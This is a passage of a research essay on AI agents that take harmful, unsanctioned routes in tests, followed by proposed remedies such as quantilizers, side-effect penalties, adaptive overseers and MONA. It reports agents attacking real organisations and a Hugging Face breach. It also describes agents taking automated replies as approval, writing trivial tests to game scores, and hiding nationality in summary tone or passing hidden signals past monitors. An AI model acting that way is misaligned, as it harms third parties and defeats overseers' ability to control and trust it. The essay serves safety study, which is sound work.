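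A more serious case came to light on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

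In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a term that recalls the Outcome Pump. But most runs went as AISI intended, and the 10 that didn't are not independent of each other, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

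AISI then used a simulation to test for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. The filters were off again, and the task didn't call for such an attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one against out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

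Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. A model that attempts an attack in 30% of runs and succeeds one time in five completes one in 6% of runs, while an equally willing model that nearly always succeeds completes one in close to 30%. AISI also found that Astra took more unsanctioned actions of other kinds, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Still, Astra may not be nearly five times as willing as Sol.

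### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In the largest incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and written.

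METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

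The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they were looking for a way around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. They used harmful means to pursue the instrumental goal of learning about the scorer, as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. But the harmful step did not improve their chance of success, and it looked useful only because they were wrong about the test.

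A system can choose a dangerous plan even when a safer one would work just as well, because it misjudges what success requires. An argument that counts only the plans that would actually succeed leaves out this danger.

### What such a rate measures

Rates for the same model vary widely from test to test. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no constraints in Li and colleagues' scenarios, but it tried to cheat in 9.1% of AISI's hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of those tests, completed the simulated supply-chain attack in 6.3% of runs, and took unsanctioned action on the live internet in one of 35 runs.

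Small changes in the scenario can matter as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues used two scenarios in which an agent checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and writes a report. The agents committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal.

The rate can also depend on which runs are counted. About 58% of the agents on the Hugging Face message board joined the attack, but the attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in those experiments. Most of the others presumably never had to decide whether to join, because they never found the board. The agents that did find it were influencing one another, so 700 participants are much weaker evidence than 700 separate decisions would be.

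Estimating how often agents would cause harm in ordinary use also requires knowing how often ordinary work puts them in such a position. If one job in 1,000 involved a conflict like those Lee and colleagues built, a violation rate of 43.6% would mean about 436 violations per million jobs. The one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real figure. Li and colleagues warn against reading their own rates as estimates of how often deployed agents misbehave.

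Most of the harm in these tests is also modest compared with what Bensinger had in mind. Falsifying trial data or sending a payment without approval could do serious damage, and a successful supply-chain attack could reach many computers, but none of the agents tried to kill anyone or take control of a country. The tests show that agents sometimes choose harmful means that nobody asked for. They don't show whether agents would choose more harmful means to reach a goal as ambitious as whole-brain emulation.

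### Were the tests to blame?

Sceptics think the set-up explains much of this behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them open internet access and removed the filters. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. Mistakes in some of its prompts led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations partly because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

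Configuration errors can't fully explain this behavior, since some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. People who deploy agents will also make mistakes, so if an agent behaves well only when its instructions contain no errors, its misbehavior is still evidence about the agent.

The instructions were sometimes ambiguous as well. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had listed the systems in scope but hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. Clearer rules seem to help a good deal. In the study by Lee and colleagues, agents broke a rule roughly five times as often when it was in a document as when the user had stated it. But they still broke the user's rule in 8.5% of runs under pressure. When AISI rewrote its simulation's instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally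 carried out a complete attack on targets that weren't on the list.

A model that has to hack a fictional company may also be role-playing, treating everything it meets as part of the fiction. AISI can't say for certain when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and calls the evidence so far mixed. For the simulated attacks, it names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. That awareness could bias a result in either direction, since a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks no one can get hurt.

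If the agent was role-playing, its behaviour would be less sinister, but the real maintainer it was trying to deceive would be no safer. Role-play also doesn't explain some of the Hugging Face records well. METR describes agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. At least one agent, quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

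One way to reduce the problem is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced test runs that none of their models could reliably tell from real use. They gave four advanced models the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. Models may have behaved better because the situation seemed real. A simpler explanation is that sabotage wouldn't have helped with their assigned work, whereas the harmful acts in the other tests were all ways to finish a task or get a better score.

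METR's own investigation also has limits. It relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to read transcripts too long for people to read in full. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, although METR reported that any redactions that affected its conclusions were explicitly noted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what outsiders would need for a fuller answer, including the ability to rerun the models and search the training data for similar incidents. Without that access, it is hard to say how much of the behaviour was due to this particular test. One of the investigators nevertheless called the incident "a major warning shot", writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

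### Do harder tasks make harm more likely?

If the argument that most successful plans are dangerous is right, agents should cause more harm as goals get harder, provided that only dangerous plans can overcome the difficulty. The incidents offer some support for this. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and agents with impossible tasks did most of the searching for ways to cheat that led to the Hugging Face attack.

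When a task is impossible, every plan that gets a passing score cheats, however weak the agent or small the task, whereas a hard task may have an honest solution that takes skill to find. The evidence shows that some agents turn to harmful means when no honest plan can succeed, or when they think none can. These studies didn't test whether agents do so more often as honest success becomes harder but remains possible. A researcher could test this by leaving the same forbidden shortcut in every version of a task and changing only how often honest work succeeds.

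Hard tasks may also lead to more harm just because they take longer. An agent that breaks a serious rule at one obstacle in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of doing so in a task with 10 obstacles, but an 86% chance in a task with 2,000, if the obstacles are independent. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, pressure to finish raised the median number of actions with software tools from 22 to 41 per run. Some of the extra violations may have come from the extra work, but half of them occurred before any automated notice, which suggests that the instructions to finish also had an effect of their own.

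### Does better training make it less likely?

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The gap between the best and worst models on the same scenarios also suggests that training matters. Developers evidently can produce an agent that usually stops when a rule forbids the next step.

They don't reliably improve on their own earlier models, though. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios, the rate of violations fell for five and rose for four. The only two statistically significant changes were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

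The results for OpenAI's two most recent models in these tests are particularly mixed. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it says that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* collects further results, including one from a "honeypot", a test that deliberately leaves a forbidden route open. The table shows these figures alongside AISI's.

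| Behaviour | Who tested it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour in a hacking honeypot | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions from other agents | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI trained away the particular failures it knew about but didn't fix the underlying problem. As further evidence, it cites the smaller gains in realistic work settings, where Astra misbehaved a third to half as often as Sol. In simulated coding work, the most serious flags were about half as common for Astra as for Sol, but the milder ones were almost equally common.

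Narrow training would explain this pattern, but it might also arise because a blatant violation in a honeypot is probably easier to train away than a borderline decision in everyday work. Serious misbehaviour also fell by half across more than 54,000 simulated tasks, which is hard to dismiss as the effect of training against a few known tests. The increase on AISI's test is the difficult result for OpenAI, because it involves a harmful route that Astra's training had evidently not stopped it from taking.

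Even if agents take harmful routes at the same rate from one model to the next, the harm could grow as models become more capable. An agent that attacks the wrong target once in 100 runs is a much bigger problem if its attacks usually work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. AISI had also told the models to break in, so the result doesn't show how often they would do so unasked.

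## Can a system be made to draw only on safer plans?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI allowed that a system could be safe if it chose from a much narrower set of plans, but the set would still have to be strong enough for at least one task that "saves the world". A system that can only buy milk would be safe but wouldn't meet this condition. Several groups have proposed ways to make a system both safe and useful, but each reduces the chance of success.

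### The best of the ordinary plans

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor for a system called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution*, a weighting over plans that the designers trust, such as how likely a person is to carry out each one. The system ranks these plans by how well they serve its goal and draws at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative weights. If $q$ is 1, it imitates people. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only plans a person might conceivably choose.

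Suppose the goal is to reduce deaths from cancer. Spreading another fatal disease would achieve that, because its victims would die before they got cancer. Hardly anyone would try this, so the plan has a very low probability in the base distribution. A quantilizer will therefore rarely choose it, even if it ranks first.

Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the total weight means multiplying what remains by $1/q$, so that it adds up to one again. If $D(\pi)$ is the chance of plan $\pi$ in the base distribution and $Q(\pi)$ is its chance under the quantilizer, then

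$$Q(\pi) \leq \frac{D(\pi)}{q}$$

Let $c(\pi)$ be the harm that the plan does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by $c(\pi)$ and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_\pi Q(\pi)\,c(\pi) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_\pi D(\pi)\,c(\pi)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the system imitated people. The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful or why, so they avoid the problem with the Outcome Pump, where the user had to think of every bad route in advance.

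For example, if one base plan in 10,000 does harm of size 1,000 and the rest do none, the expected harm of the base distribution is 0.1.

| $q$ | Limit on expected harm | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

When $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the top 100 of every 10,000 plans. If the harmful plan is among them, it comes up once in 100 draws on average. When $q$ is 0.0001, the harmful plan may be the only one left. For smaller values of $q$, the limit is higher than the worst possible outcome, so it no longer guarantees anything.

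### Hard goals need a small $q$

The inequality limits success in the same way. If a share $p$ of the base plans would work, the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most $p/q$. For example, if one in a million human plans for whole-brain emulation would work and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. To succeed reliably, it needs a $q$ of one in a million or less, the value in the last row of the table.

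If a share $h$ of the base plans is harmful, a quantilizer that always succeeds may do harm with probability up to $h/p$. The guarantee is therefore useful only if harmful plans are much rarer than successful ones among the base plans. If one base plan in a billion were harmful, the probability of harm would be at most 0.1%, even for this goal.

If the quantilizer ranks plans by whether they work and $q$ equals $p$, it draws at random from the plans that succeed. This is the same as Bensinger's thought experiment, except that it favors human plans instead of short ones. Taylor's method changes the weighting, which could help a great deal, but it still selects for success. For a very hard goal, its safety depends on what the rare successful plans in the base distribution are like.

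A language model is an obvious source of human-like plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes prompting one to explain how a good person would accomplish a task, sampling many answers and keeping the best. A single sample is about as safe and as weak as a person's plan. With more samples, the model may write as an unusually gifted scientist, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. The post concludes that quantilizing adds danger roughly as fast as it adds power. It also takes a lot of computation, since finding a one-in-a-million plan requires about a million samples.

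A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't imitate people at all, and might well be safer than those. He thought the loss of safety from filtering mattered less than the risk that the base distribution was already unsafe. That seems right for modest goals, which need little filtering. For goals beyond human science, both problems are serious, because a model asked for a plan that worked may infer that an AI wrote the plan.

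Developers already use a close relative of quantilizing called *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a scoring program picks one. The chance that a given answer appears among $N$ samples is at most $N$ times its chance in one sample, so expected harm is at most $N$ times that of a single sample. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that as $N$ grows, the chosen answers can differ substantially from typical ones and do poorly by the standard people care about. The paper proposes lowering an answer's score when that score is uncertain.

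The penalty in reinforcement learning for moving away from the starting model also limits how much more likely a plan can become. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result makes no plan more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was in the starting model. The limit is a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 485 million when it is 0.05.

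### Where quantilizers fail

Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose an agent chooses each step separately with $q$ at 0.5, so that each step can be twice as likely as in the base distribution. A particular sequence of 22 steps can then be about four million times as likely. The original limit of $1/q$ still holds if the harms of the steps simply add up, but many of the worst plans are harmful only as a whole. The agent could instead rank complete plans before starting, but then it couldn't adapt as it went along.

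A second problem arises if ordinary actions have enormous consequences that nobody can foresee. Suppose half of all ordinary plans eventually do a million units of good and half do a million units of harm, so the good and harm cancel out. A quantilizer with $q$ at 0.5 might draw only from the harmful half. The limit on harm still holds, but that limit is a million units. For this reason, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) found that quantilizers have the best guarantee when plans can be much worse than they look but not much better. If unforeseen effects can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

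It doesn't help to score each plan for human-likeness, add this to its usefulness score and choose the highest total. *when to use quantilization* points out that such a system tends to settle on one plan, which may contain all the hidden harm. A quantilizer's random draw protects it by spreading the risk over many plans.

The method also has to rule out handing the job to a more dangerous system. An agent whose goal is only a good-enough result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer avoids this if building a maximiser is rare in the base distribution. Assuming it is rare was safer in 2015 than it is now, because people now routinely give their work to AI agents.

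Carey tested the idea in three simple environments where an agent could score well without doing the intended task. A simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although it was meant to travel. A car stuck between two hills earned reward for moving right, although it was meant to reach a finish line. The third environment was a pinball game in which a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey collected between 380 and 3,835 human attempts at each and trained quantilizers on the best of them.

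Ordinary reinforcement learning found the loophole every time, and the hopping robot learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers beat it in all three environments, but they beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, where the version with $q$ at 0.01 did substantially better. In the other two environments, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the method's best result came where it had no guarantee. The quantilizers also had to learn to imitate the top attempts from limited data, which introduced errors that the theory doesn't cover.

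### Subtracting points for side effects

Another approach keeps the maximiser but changes how it scores plans, so that damaging ones no longer get the highest score. The designers then have to measure damage without listing everything people value.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring an agent's side effects by which states it can no longer reach, or can no longer reach as quickly. The *reachability* of a state is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73, and one the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. The penalty for an action is the average loss of reachability, over all states, compared with doing nothing.

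Suppose a room has 200 possible states, and the vase is intact in 100 of them. For simplicity, let $\gamma$ be 1, so that the penalty depends only on which states the robot can still reach. If the robot moves a chair, it can move the chair back, so there is no penalty. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach 100 of the 200 states, so the penalty is 0.5.

The size of this penalty depends on how finely the designers describe the room. If they distinguish ten arrangements of the broken pieces, there are 100 states with an intact vase and 1,000 with a broken one, and the penalty for breaking it falls to about 0.09. Thorstad used Dreamland to raise the same problem. The penalty also applies to all irreversible changes, including those people want, such as using up the toy train's battery.

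A more serious gap is that the penalty counts only losses. An agent that seizes a power grid can reach more states than before. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Alex Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises gains as well. The designers pick a set of extra goals and work out the best the agent could do at each one after taking an action. The penalty is the total size of the changes in these figures, up or down, compared with doing nothing.

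Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the full rule. If $R$ is the original reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ is doing nothing, the new reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

$\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. In effect, the rule penalises changes in something close to power as Turner's theorems define it. If seizing the grid helps with nearly any goal, it will change how well the agent could achieve nearly any set of extra goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated extra goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing their tasks. The experiments used small grid worlds, where these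 agents compared favourably with agents that used a reachability penalty.

The rule assumes a weighting over the extra goals but needs none over plans, because the agent still takes the plan with the highest score. If the penalty outweighs the advantage of the best dangerous plan, the number of dangerous plans doesn't matter. Suppose that, after doing nothing, an agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three extra goals, 40 in total. Renting a laboratory would change these scores to 11, 10 and 19, a scaled penalty of 2/40, or 0.05. Seizing every computer it can reach would change them to 30, 25 and 45, a penalty of 60/40, or 1.5.

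If renting works half the time, seizing works 95% of the time, and success is worth 1, then an agent with $\lambda = 1$ gets 0.45 for renting, −0.55 for seizing and 0 for doing nothing. It therefore rents the laboratory and accepts an alignment tax of 45 percentage points in its chance of success. But if the goal is so hard that renting works only 1% of the time, no value of $\lambda$ makes renting the best choice. The agent seizes the computers if $\lambda$ is below about 0.63 and does nothing if it is above that. The penalty can make a safe plan more attractive than a dangerous one, but only if the safe plan is likely enough to succeed to justify its own small penalty.

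Overman and Bayati list three weaknesses of the original method. The method requires calculating the best possible performance on every extra goal, which is impractical outside small worlds. It offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harm. A further weakness is that the formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent built a second machine that it couldn't control, that machine could become very powerful without changing the agent's own figures much.

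### A penalty for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty to language models by replacing the extra goals with overseers. Each overseer is a smaller model that scores every proposed action, and different overseers can have different standards for what is good. The penalty is the total difference between the proposed action's scores and those of a cautious default action.

Their system also adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. If $\ell_t$ is the harm at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the user will accept, the rule is

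$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\eta$ at 0.1, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to cancel one violation, which holds the long-run rate near one in 20. Overman and Bayati proved that the average can't stay above the target, whatever situations the agent meets, provided that the default action is harmless and the overseers can tell other actions apart from it.

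They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often do better by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose among about five actions at each step, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows the averages for one game over 10 runs of 100 steps, counting only violations that the agent could have avoided.

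| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward, since a difference of 1.5 points is well within the variation between runs. The strictest target reduced the reward by over a quarter. In a second experiment, weak overseers kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent close to its target rate of bad submissions, though the agent solved fewer problems than it would have without them.

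This is encouraging for frequent, moderate harms of the kind that AI agents cause in tests. It helps much less against the plans that worry Bensinger, because the system becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is better suited to controlling long-run rates of harm than to preventing extremely rare catastrophes. The game also gives the agent a short list of actions, so the overseers never have to recognise danger in a long plan whose steps each look harmless.

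### Steps that an overseer can judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address such plans in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, success at the end of a task makes all the steps that led to it more likely, whether or not anyone understands why they worked. MONA instead rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, regardless of what actually happens later.

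Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by creating email accounts and using them to spread ransomware. Under ordinary training, the ransom payments would make the agent more likely to create the accounts. Under MONA, the reward for creating them depends only on the overseer's opinion of that step, so the payments give the agent no reason to set up the scheme. MONA therefore raises the probability of plans whose steps each look promising to the overseer beforehand, rather than plans that turn out to work.

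Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough tests.

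In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored better than it could have without knowing the nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, a Welsh teacher got a favourable summary, while an English teacher with identical finances got a doubtful one. The MONA model scored about as well as an honest reviewer could, and changing the nationality on the application did not affect its performance.

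The third was a grid world in which the agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in to collect the reward twice. An agent that looked only one step ahead, guided by an overseer's approval, did the task as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent sometimes had to plan further ahead to do the task, but they could still find a planning distance at which it succeeded without cheating.

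The approval has to come from judging the step, not from its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the model being trained learned to pass hidden signals to the copy. This requirement makes MONA harder to use, because checking the outcome is usually the easiest way to tell whether a step was good.

MONA also can't prevent a harmful act that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. An agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step. Designers can reduce both problems by making steps small enough to judge accurately. MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that already tends to scheme, for example because of its earlier training, might still do so.

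MONA gives up good plans that no overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a mistake until they saw how the game developed, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. An overseer can still approve a good idea that they would never have had themselves, so a MONA agent can do better than one that only imitates people. Whether it could reach a goal like whole-brain emulation depends on whether experts would recognise the steps as progress or whether many would look like mistakes at first, as Move 37 did.

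Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still small enough for monitoring to handle. They wrote this more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
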